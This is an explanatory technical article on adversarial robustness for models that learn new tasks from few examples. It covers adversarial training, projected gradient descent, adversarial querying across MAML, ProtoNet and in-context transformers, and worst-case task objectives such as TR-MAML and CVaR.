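# Adversarial robustness of models that generalise across tasks

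## Adversarial examples, adversarial training and learning across tasks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right output even when someone has slightly altered the input to cause a wrong one. Most early research concerned models with a single fixed task, such as sorting photographs into ten categories. The standard remedy, adversarial training, was developed for such models, and consists of training the model on inputs altered in the most damaging way available. Developers now train many models on a large collection of tasks so that the models can perform a new one from a few labelled examples or a description in words. The question for these models is whether robustness acquired on the training tasks carries over to new tasks.

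### Small changes to an input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a label they had chosen. They altered pictures of various objects so that AlexNet classified them all as ostriches. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, too small for a person to notice.

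Random noise of that size has almost no effect. In the same paper, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got every digit wrong after a deliberately chosen change about one sixteenth the size of that noise.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of such tiny changes to the large number of values in an input. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the total by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. The shift grows with n, even though no value moves by more than ε. For example, a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels holds 21,168 values, and moving each by 0.03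 on a scale from 0 to 1 has roughly the same effect as moving 635 of them from one end of the scale to the other. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. In their example, which reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprint, changing each value in a picture of a panda by 0.007 was enough for a network to classify it as a gibbon.

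To say how small a change is, one needs a norm (a measure of length) and a budget ε. A perturbation δ, the vector that the attacker adds to the input x, is norm-bounded when its length is at most ε. Two norms cover nearly all the work on this subject:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any single value. A common budget for images is ε = 8/255. The 255 arises because an 8-bit image stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually divides these values by 255 before passing them to the network. The attacker may therefore change every value by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A value of 3 can fall only to 0 because attacks clip the result to the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples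 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

The ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of the perturbation, which the attacker can spread over many values or concentrate in a few. Changing all 21,168 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 4.6, and an attacker with that ℓ2 budget could instead change only twenty values, each from black to white. The same ε therefore allows different perturbations under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Theoretical work often accounts for this by writing the ℓ2 budget for an input with d values as ε√d, the length of a vector whose entries all equal ε. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) uses this convention.

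Neither norm captures what people mean by "looks the same". A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks unchanged but may lie far outside the budget. Norms are still popular because they are precise and easy to optimise over.

### Adversarial training on a single task

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ (the network's weights) that make the average loss small, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network's output on input x fits the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built the attacker into that objective:

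$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here 𝒟 is the distribution that examples come from. The inner maximum is an attack that finds the permitted change δ that most increases the loss for a given image and the current network. The outer minimum is training against that attack. Because the maximum is inside the expectation, the attacker can choose a different δ for each image.

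If the worst-case loss on an image (the inner maximum of the objective) is small enough, no perturbation within the budget fools the network on that image, though larger perturbations or other kinds of changes may still do so. In practice, nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes the input in repeated small steps that raise the loss.

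Mądry and his co-authors tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 pixel levels. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Robust accuracy, the share classified correctly after an attack, was 45.8%.

A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and the perturbation budget used to measure it. The same network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget causes an error. Any actual attack can miss some of the perturbations that cause errors, so published figures are upper bounds on this share. Robust accuracy also requires answers to be correct,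 not just stable. A five-class classifier that always outputs "fox" is immune to perturbation but scores 20% if the classes are equally common.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

A task here is a prediction problem with its own data distribution and labels. Suppose a biologist wants to tell apart five animal species and has five labelled photographs of each. This is called a 5-way 5-shot task because it has five classes and five examples per class. The 25 labelled photographs are the support set. A query is another photograph of one of the five species, which the model has to classify. Adaptation is any process that turns the shared model, which has no classes for these species, into a classifier for this task.

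Researchers make many such tasks from one larger dataset. Mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of 600 colour images, each 84 by 84 pixels. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, used 64 of the classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. To make a training task, researchers draw some classes at random from the 64, then some images of each class for the support set and others as queries. This random procedure defines a task distribution. There are about 7.6 million ways to choose five classes from 64, so the same combination rarely comes up twice during training. Meta-learning means training a model over many tasks so that it adapts well to a new one.

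A test task uses classes from the 20 that training left out. It is new in that sense and in no stronger one: its images come from the same source, in the same format, and the procedure that generates it is the same or nearly so. (Snell and his co-authors found it helpful to train on tasks with more classes than the test tasks had.)

Three methods of adaptation turn up again and again in work on robustness.

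- **MAML.** Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, adapt by ordinary training cut very short. From shared parameters θ the model takes one or a few gradient steps on the support set, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), with α the step size. Meta-training adjusts the starting point θ so that the loss on the queries is low after those steps, which requires differentiating through the steps themselves.
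- **ProtoNet.** The prototypical networks of Snell and colleagues change no parameters during adaptation. A network turns each image into a vector, the average of a class's support vectors becomes the prototype of that class, and a query takes the label of the nearest prototype.
- **R2-D2.** Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*, hold most of the network fixed within a task and fit only the last layer, by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty λ on large weights). The solution is a formula, W = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y, where X holds the features of the support images and Y their labels. With 25 support images the matrix to invert is only 25 by 25, so the fit is quick.

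With in-context learning, a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, receives the labelled examples followed by the query as input, and outputs an answer without changing its weights. The examples in the prompt are called demonstrations and serve as the support set. ProtoNet also leaves its weights unchanged, but its designers specified the rule for using the examples, which is to average them and then compare distances, whereas a transformer has to learn its rule during training.

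For all of these methods, the attacker usually perturbs the query after the model has adapted to a clean support set or clean demonstrations.

### Two meanings of transfer

Robustness transfer means robust accuracy on a task that the model was not adversarially trained on. In the biologist's case, a developer would first have adversarially trained the model on other classes, the model would adapt to the 25 clean photographs, and an attacker would then perturb the queries.

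Generalising to new tasks is separate from adversarial robustness. A model can learn to recognise five unfamiliar species from a few photographs and still misclassify every perturbed query, and a highly robust CIFAR-10 classifier has no output for an eleventh class. But because δ = 0 is always within the perturbation budget, a model's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, so a model that adapts badly will look fragile whatever the attacker does. Robust accuracy is therefore best read alongside clean accuracy, for which the baseline on a 5-way task is the 20% achieved by guessing.

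The older literature also uses "transfer" for attacks, because an adversarial example made for one network often fools a second network trained for the same task. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed digits until one small network misclassified all of them, then gave them to a network of a different size, which misclassified 20.3%. Random noise of greater magnitude caused the second network no errors. Robustness transfer, by contrast, occurs between tasks that share a model, and it helps the defender rather than the attacker.

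Transferred attacks are also weaker than direct ones, which matters when judging claims of robustness. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against seven steps of PGD computed on the network itself. Its accuracy rose to 64.2% when the attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and to 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images, when it was computed on a copy with ordinary training.

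### The cost in computation and in data

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training because it runs an attack before every weight update. With the seven-step PGD that Mądry and his co-authors used on CIFAR-10, each batch of images needs seven gradient computations to build the perturbations and one to update the network, whereas ordinary training needs only the last. Adversarial training also needs a larger network. When they trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting a single class for every input, although ordinary training made the same networks accurate. Some defences need less computation, but Kumano cites a series of them whose apparent robustness vanished under stronger attacks, and notes that developers must generally repeat adversarial training for each new task. Meta-learning adds further computation. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021),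 in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, observe that MAML already nests one optimisation inside another, even without an attack.

More computing power would solve that problem, but not the shortage of data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) found that the robust CIFAR-10 network could fit its training images completely, even under attack, but classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly. The paper also proved that such a gap can be unavoidable. Its model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each input is y times an unknown mean vector plus Gaussian noise, in d dimensions. The mean has length √d, and the noise has a standard deviation σ of order d^(1/4) in each coordinate. One labelled example is then enough to train a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. For low error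 under ℓ∞ attack with a constant budget ε, every learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows as ε²√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

A rough calculation shows where the √d comes from. Suppose the weights of a linear classifier are the average of n examples, each multiplied by its label. Each weight is then off by about σ/√n. On a new, unaltered input, these errors largely cancel, and the classifier is correct by a margin of about d. An attacker who moves each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight cuts that margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, in which the errors do not cancel. When noise dominates the weights, the cut is about ε·d·d^(1/4)/√n. The cut stays below the margin only if n exceeds about ε²√d.

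It is less clear how far this applies to photographs, because the result depends on the data. In a second model, where every coordinate is either +1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues showed that a classifier needs no extra examples if it first rounds each value to the nearer of the two. Ordinary images do not allow such a simple fix, and the CIFAR-10 figures suggest that tens of thousands of training images were too few for robustness.

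The biologist has 25 images. Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) conclude in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* that the conventional approach, adversarial training on the task at hand, fails in such cases. The 64 training classes of mini-ImageNet contain 38,400 images, and a developer could run adversarial training on all of those once, in advance, but none of them shows the five species the model will later have to recognise under attack.

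## The training objective: from one task to an average over tasks

A developer who cannot run adversarial training on the biologist's 25 photographs can instead draw thousands of practice tasks from other classes. The developer lets the model adapt to each task, attacks the adapted model, and adjusts the shared parameters until the average loss under attack is low. The formula for this procedure is the single-task objective of Mądry and his co-authors with three changes.

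### Building the objective

The first change from the single-task objective is that the attacker faces a model already adapted to the task, rather than one with parameters θ. The adaptation procedure A takes the shared parameters θ and a support set S and returns the parameters A(θ, S) of a classifier F for that task. The classifier's loss on an attacked query (x, y) is the maximum of L(F with parameters A(θ, S), x + δ, y) over all permitted δ.

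The second change is an average over support sets. Five other photographs of each species would have given the biologist a slightly different classifier, and training should not depend on a lucky draw. The third is an average over tasks 𝒯, drawn from the task distribution p. Together these give the general objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

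Goldblum and colleagues train few-shot classifiers on this objective and call the method adversarial querying. They leave the sampling of the task implicit in the sampling of S.

The symbols, read from left to right, follow the order of events. The developer chooses θ before anyone knows the task. The task, its support set and a query come next. The attacker moves last, so δ can depend on everything drawn so far, including the adapted classifier and the correct label. The maximum does not affect S, so the model adapts to clean examples. Goldblum and his co-authors justify attacking the query on the grounds that queries represent the data the model will meet after adaptation, so a low loss on attacked queries is a direct estimate of robust accuracy on the new task.

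If the distribution contains only one task, and A ignores the support set and returns θ unchanged, the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

Developers cannot average over every possible task, so they average over T sampled ones. Kumano proves that, for a simplified transformer that classifies Gaussian data, the expected gap between the two averages is at most a constant divided by √T. Halving this bound takes four times as many training tasks. The guarantee covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks.

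### What A is for each kind of model

In fine-tuning, A is a short run of gradient descent. For MAML with a single step, A(θ, S) is θ′ = θ − α∇ℓ_S(θ), where ℓ_S is the average loss on the support set. The developer needs to know how the attacked query loss responds to a change in θ, although the loss depends on θ only through θ′. The chain rule gives the answer. If δ* is the perturbation that the attack found, and it stays fixed while the gradient is computed, then

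$$\nabla_\theta\, L(F_{\theta'}, x+\delta^*, y) = \big(I-\alpha\nabla^2 \ell_S(\theta)\big)\,\nabla_{\theta'} L(F_{\theta'}, x+\delta^*, y)$$

The right-hand factor is the gradient that ordinary adversarial training would use. The matrix in front corrects it for the adaptation step and contains second derivatives of the support loss, which take a lot of computation. Some versions of MAML leave them out to reduce computation.

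For R2-D2, A is the ridge regression that fits the last layer. MetaOptNet, another method that Goldblum and colleagues test, replaces the regression with a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to leave a wide margin between classes. In ProtoNet, the class averages serve as the last layer. In all three methods, the shared parameters θ affect the loss in two ways, because they determine the features of both the attacked query and the clean support images from which A builds the classifier. Training on the general objective accounts for both effects at once. A developer who adversarially trains a feature network first and attaches a few-shot classifier afterwards adjusts the features without accounting for their effect on how that classifier is built.

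When the model adapts through a prompt, A(θ, S) is θ together with the demonstrations S, and the classifier maps x to the transformer's output on the prompt (S, x). The rest of the formula stays the same. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers May Be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2025) analyses an objective of this form, with clean demonstrations and an attacked query.

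### Where the maximum stands

In the general objective, the maximum is inside the average, so the attack is chosen separately for each query. Moving the maximum outside gives a different problem, and a small example shows how much the two differ. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, A and B, with one query each, and the attacker can use only two perturbations, left and right. The entries are the losses of one model.

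| | Left | Right | Worse of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Task B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An attacker who knows the task pushes left on A and right on B, for an average loss of (1.0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. An attacker who must use one perturbation for both tasks does best by pushing left, for an average loss of 0.6. An attacker who can also choose the task pushes left on A every time, for a loss of 1.0.

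The order of these three numbers is no accident. Write L_𝒯(δ) for the loss on task 𝒯 under perturbation δ. Then for any model

$$\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\big[L_{\mathcal{T}}(\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\big[\max_{\delta} L_{\mathcal{T}}(\delta)\big]\;\le\;\max_{\mathcal{T}}\,\max_{\delta} L_{\mathcal{T}}(\delta)$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an attacker who can pick a perturbation for each task can also pick the same one for all of them. Its two sides are equal only if a single perturbation is the worst for (almost) every task. The right-hand inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

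The choice also affects which model training selects. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.7 on both tasks under both perturbations. Its loss is lower than the first model's under attacks chosen per task (0.7 versus 0.9) and on the worst task (0.7 versus 1.0), but higher under a shared attack (0.7 versus 0.6). Training against the shared attack would select the first model, even though an attacker who knows the task can raise its loss further.

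*Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) proves the corresponding result for inputs within a single task. A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input, like a semi-transparent sticker on a camera lens. The expected loss under such a perturbation lies between the loss on clean data and the loss under attacks chosen separately for each input. Ordinary adversarial training therefore minimises an upper bound on the loss that a universal perturbation can cause. In the paper's experiments, it gave strong protection but considerably reduced accuracy on clean data.

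Their remedy is to split each training batch into small groups of s images and compute one perturbation per group, so the maximum is taken once for each group rather than for each image or for all images together. With s = 1 this is adversarial training. Each doubling of s lowers the loss that the attacker can reach or leaves it unchanged, but the loss stays above the universal value. With this method, accuracy on clean data fell by no more than 5%, and the models withstood universal perturbations about three times as large in image classification and five times as large in semantic segmentation, where the model labels every pixel.

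The usual classification loss has no upper limit, so an attacker who uses one perturbation to maximise the average loss over many images or tasks can gain more from one very confident mistake by the network than from several ordinary ones. If task A's loss under "left" were 10 instead of 1.0, left would remain the best shared attack even alongside sixteen tasks like B, on all of which right does more damage. Mummadi and colleagues cap each image's loss during the attack at the value it takes when the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.2, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering that probability further.

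Attacks that work across tasks also exist outside such examples. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) concerns CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify images into any categories a user names. The paper uses "super transferability" to mean that a single perturbation works across images, datasets, models and tasks at once. Such an attack corresponds to the left-hand side of the inequality, with further averages over datasets and models.

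An attacker may also see the photograph but not know which task the model has adapted to. For example, they might upload a picture to a service whose many customers each have their own set of categories. The perturbation can then depend on the picture but must work across all the tasks in which the picture might appear, so the maximum is inside the average over pictures and outside the average over tasks. Training on the general objective also covers this case, since it assumes an attacker who knows more.

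### Robust loss at two stages

The general objective puts all the weight on attacked queries and none on clean ones, and it leaves adaptation undefended. Wang and colleagues make both choices adjustable. Let ℓ(θ; D) be the average clean loss on a dataset D, and R(θ; D) the average loss when every input in D carries its worst permitted perturbation. With N training tasks, support sets S_i and query sets Q_i, their objective is

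$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell(\theta_i';Q_i)+\gamma_{\text{out}}\,R(\theta_i';Q_i)\Big]$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_i'=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\Big[\ell(\theta_i;S_i)+\gamma_{\text{in}}\,R(\theta_i;S_i)\Big]$$

The first line is the meta-update, which improves the shared parameters, and the second is adaptation. In practice, the "arg min" is a few gradient steps starting from θ, because a full minimisation could erase the influence of the starting point and leave nothing to meta-learn.

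| γ_in | γ_out | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Plain MAML, with no attack anywhere |
| 0 | positive | Clean adaptation, then clean and attacked query loss together |
| 0 | towards infinity | Clean adaptation, then attacked query loss alone: adversarial querying |
| positive | positive | Attacks at both stages |
| positive | 0 | Attacks during adaptation, then clean query loss alone |

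The infinite weight simply removes the clean term. Dividing the first line by 1 + γ_out leaves the best θ unchanged and gives the clean loss a weight of 1/(1 + γ_out) and the attacked loss a weight of γ_out/(1 + γ_out). These weights are 5/6 and 1/6 at γ_out = 0.2, the value that Wang and colleagues use, and they approach 0 and 1 as γ_out grows. Any positive γ_out with γ_in = 0 confines the attacks to the queries, but only the limit of infinite γ_out gives the general objective stated above.

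The limit makes sense only when R is a loss on the correct label. Wang and colleagues also allow a second form of R, taken from a method called TRADES, which compares the network's output on the perturbed input with its output on the original and does not use the label. This term is zero for a network that outputs "fox" with full confidence for every picture. The clean loss then has to stay in the objective, because no other term depends on the label.

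A positive γ_in means that the developer's training procedure perturbs the support images while the model adapts, to make the adapted model more robust. This is different from an attacker tampering with the support set before the model sees it. It takes a lot of computation, because every practice task then needs two rounds of attacks. If the developer keeps the same adaptation procedure at deployment, the biologist would also have to run an attack on the 25 photographs before using the classifier. Wang and colleagues found that γ_in added almost no robustness once γ_out was positive.

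The objective in the last row of the table is of little use to a developer who wants robustness. Goldblum and colleagues point out that it trains a model for clean accuracy after a robust form of adaptation, rather than for accuracy under attack.

Using both γ_in and γ_out suits methods that adapt by minimising a loss. ProtoNet adapts only by averaging features, and a transformer only by processing its prompt, so γ_out applies to both but neither has an adaptation loss to which γ_in could add a term. A developer can still perturb their support examples, but must separately define what the perturbation should maximise.

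### What an average hides

Suppose a model has 50% robust accuracy on nine tasks and 0% on a tenth. Its average is 45%, the same as that of a model with 45% on all ten. The biologist has only one task, and with the first model there is a one in ten chance that it is the unprotected one. Training on the average has the same problem, because raising robust accuracy by two points on each of the nine easier tasks improves the average more than raising it from 0% to 15% on the tenth.

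Accuracy varies widely between tasks even without an attacker. In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) ran an existing few-shot method on 500 random 5-way 1-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet. Mean clean accuracy was about 69%, but accuracy on individual tasks ranged from 37.33% to nearly 100%. Few-shot learning papers usually report the mean with a 95% confidence interval, here 68.07% to 69.85%. That interval measures uncertainty in the mean and would shrink with more test tasks. It doesn't measure the variation between tasks, which had a standard deviation of about ten points.

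Fu and his co-authors also found that the two measures rank methods differently. One method was 3.64 points behind another on average but 0.25 points ahead on the worst task. The 0.25-point gap is too small to be strong evidence, since it compares only one task out of 500 for each method. Some of the spread between tasks must also come from the random choice of support set rather than the classes, because in a 1-shot task a single unrepresentative photograph can spoil the results for a whole class.

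### Objectives that guard against the worst tasks

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, replace the average over tasks by a maximum. Their method, TR-MAML, looks for the starting point θ whose loss after adaptation is lowest on the hardest of n training tasks. If F_i(θ) is the average loss after adaptation on task i, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \max_{i} F_i(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\,\max_{p}\,\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i F_i(\theta)$$

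where the weights p_i are non-negative and add up to 1. The two forms agree because the most damaging way to weight the tasks is to put all the weight on the hardest. The second form also suggests an algorithm. Each iteration moves θ a step downhill on the weighted loss and moves p a step uphill, then projects p back so that the weights still add up to 1. A task on which the model does badly gains weight until the model improves on it.

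They tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and counted each alphabet as one task that contains many small classification problems. Plain MAML drew problems from each alphabet in proportion to how many it allows. This sampling is extremely uneven for 20-way problems, because an alphabet of 40 characters allows about 138 billion choices of 20, while an alphabet of 20 allows one. The table gives clean accuracy on 20-way 1-shot problems.

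| | MAML | TR-MAML |
|---|---|---|
| Training alphabets, mean weighted by number of problems | 99.2% | 92.2% |
| Training alphabets, plain mean | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Training alphabets, worst | 33.9% | 82.4% |
| New alphabets, plain mean | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| New alphabets, worst | 49.7% | 58.4% |

MAML reached 99.2% accuracy on the average it was trained to optimise, but only 33.9% on one alphabet. Part of TR-MAML's gain may have a simpler cause than the maximum in its objective, since it drew every alphabet equally often and MAML did not. On 5-way problems, where the alphabets are less unequal, the two methods differed by less than three points on the worst new alphabet and had about the same mean.

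Collins and colleagues prove a guarantee only for new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks. The loss on such a task is a weighted average of the losses on the training tasks, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, apart from a term for the limited number of samples. A new alphabet is not a mixture of old ones, so the theorem does not explain the experimental gains on the new alphabets.

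*Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization* (2024) argues that minimising the maximum loss gives up too much average performance. Whether it does depends on which average is used. On Omniglot, minimising the maximum lowered the weighted mean by seven points but raised the plain mean by more than thirteen. As a compromise, the paper uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. At level β, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − β of tasks. It equals the ordinary average at β = 0 and approaches the maximum as β approaches 1.

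In the example with ten tasks, the error rates under attack are 50% on nine and 100% on one, for an average of 55%. At β = 0.5 the worst half consists of the failed task and four others, so CVaR is (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%. At β = 0.9 only the failed task remains, and CVaR is 100%. An equivalent formula avoids sorting the tasks:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta=\min_{\xi}\Big\{\xi+\tfrac{1}{1-\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}}\big[\max(\ell_{\mathcal{T}}-\xi,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

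Here ℓ_𝒯 is the loss on a task, and only tasks with a loss above the threshold ξ contribute to the second term. With ξ = 50% and β = 0.5, the formula gives 50 + 2 × (0.1 × 50) = 60, as before. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (2025) applies the same tail average to models of dynamical systems.

TR-MAML and CVaR reweight the tasks that the developer supplies. *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents AR-MAML, which instead trains a second network to generate hard tasks. The method needs tasks that a few numbers describe completely, such as sine curves, which are defined by their amplitude and phase. The generator starts from a simple distribution over those numbers, for example a uniform one, and reshapes it to raise the learner's loss, while the learner adapts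 to the resulting tasks. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, keeps the reshaped distribution close to the original. When Wang, Lv and colleagues removed the limit, the generator concentrated on a narrow band of curves, and the learner then failed badly on the original distribution.

They scored each method by its average error and by CVaR at β = 0.5, that is, on the worst half of the tasks. For sine curves from the uniform distribution, with five examples each, the mean squared errors were:

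| | Average | Worst half |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0.499 | 0.858 |
| TR-MAML | 0.539 | 0.868 |
| MAML trained on CVaR | 0.479 | 0.793 |
| AR-MAML | 0.459 | 0.782 |

AR-MAML's lead was much wider on tasks from its own generator (an average of 0.405 against 0.508 for MAML), but it had trained against that generator and the other methods had not. The original distribution is the fairer test. AR-MAML's lead over CVaR training is small there, and CVaR training did better on the worst half of tasks when the starting distribution was normal instead of uniform. TR-MAML was no better than MAML even on the worst half, probably because it concentrates on the single hardest task, which need not improve results on the rest of that half. AR-MAML cannot help the biologist, because there is no number to adjust that would turn a task about foxes into one about badgers. Wang, Lv and their co-authors acknowledge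 the general limitation that few-shot classification tasks may have no numbers that describe them.

TR-MAML and AR-MAML give no protection against adversarial examples, despite the word "robust" in their names. Both change which tasks the model trains on, and neither objective contains a perturbation δ or a budget ε. The 82.4% on the hardest training alphabet is accuracy on unaltered characters. AR-MAML's evaluation added noise to the output values of the support set, but the noise was random rather than chosen to cause errors.

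Nor does a bound on δ protect against a change of task. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar point about realistic variation in images, which norm-bounded perturbations cannot represent. A developer who wants both kinds of protection can put a maximum in both places:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_{i}\;\mathbb{E}_{S,\,(x,y)\sim\mathcal{T}_i}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\,x+\delta,\,y\big)\Big]$$

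For the first model in the left and right example, this objective equals 1.0. To use it, the developer must keep a running estimate of the attacked loss on every task. This is practical for 25 alphabets, but not for the 7.6 million ways to choose five classes from mini-ImageNet, unless the developer first sorts them into a manageable number of groups.

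## How the worst perturbation is found during training

Training approximates the maximum in the general objective by searching for the worst perturbation, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). If the attack used in training is too weak, the model may learn to resist only that attack.

### Projected gradient descent

PGD starts at a random point within the budget and then repeats a single update n times:

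$$\delta_0\sim\text{Uniform}\big([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d\big),\qquad \delta_{t+1}=\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,\,x+\delta_t,\,y)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL has one entry for each input value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Every value then moves by α in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping is the projection step, which returns any part of δ that has gone past ε to the boundary. The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

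Taking the sign discards the size of each gradient entry. This suits an ℓ∞ budget, which limits each pixel value separately, so even a pixel with a small effect should move as far as it can. Mądry and colleagues say that taking the sign also makes the step size easier to choose. They used seven steps of 2 pixel levels within a budget of 8 for CIFAR-10, and forty steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3 for handwritten digits.

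A linear classifier with two inputs shows the procedure at work. Its weights are w = (2, −1), and it predicts the class +1 when w·x is positive. The input is x = (0.5, 0.2) and the correct label is y = 1, so the margin y(w·x) is 0.80. The usual losses fall as the margin grows, and an attacker who wants to raise the loss therefore has to lower the margin. The gradient of the loss with respect to x is a negative multiple of w, with signs (−, +). With ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and a start at zero, PGD does the following:

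| Step | δ before projection | δ after projection | x + δ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | (0, 0) | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (−0.04, 0.04) | (−0.04, 0.04) | (0.46, 0.24) | 0.68 |
| 2 | (−0.08, 0.08) | (−0.08, 0.08) | (0.42, 0.28) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (−0.12, 0.12) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 |

Once PGD reaches the corner of the allowed region, further steps leave δ unchanged. A random start only delays this result. For example, from δ = (0.06, −0.02), where the margin is 0.94, PGD reaches the same corner after four steps.

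The final margin of 0.50 is the exact minimum. The perturbation changes the margin by 2δ₁ − δ₂, and the attacker can make each of these terms as low as possible without regard to the other. In general

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)\;=\;y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 3, so the minimum is 0.8 − 0.1 × 3. A single step of size ε from a zero start would have landed on the same point. That one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced.

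### Why deep networks need a search

The formula works because a linear model has the same weights everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input changes, and whether brightening one pixel helps the attacker can depend on how the other pixels have changed. An 84 by 84 colour image has 21,168 values. Moving each one up or down by ε gives 2 to the power of 21,168 combinations, and the worst perturbation may not be among them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in reasonable time.

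PGD finds a local maximum of the loss, a perturbation that no small change can make worse. This could be far below the true maximum, so Mądry and his co-authors ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, yet their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. One run therefore finds roughly as high a loss as many runs do. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated, higher peak that gradients never lead to.

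The simplified transformers in Kumano's theory are an exception. They use linear attention, and a mask prevents the other tokens from attending to the query. Once the demonstrations are fixed, the output is a linear function of the query, so the worst perturbation again has a formula. With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker moves the query in the direction opposite to the function's weight vector, and the margin falls by the budget times that vector's ℓ2 norm. In ordinary transformers, softmax attention makes the output nonlinear in the query.

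### One update on a batch of tasks

To train on the general objective, Goldblum and colleagues use the following loop:

1. Draw a batch of tasks, each with a support set and queries.
2. Adapt the shared parameters θ to each task on its clean support set, which gives θ′.
3. Hold θ′ fixed and run PGD on the queries.
4. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the loss on the attacked queries, and differentiate it with respect to θ.
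5. Average these gradients over the batch and move θ one step downhill.

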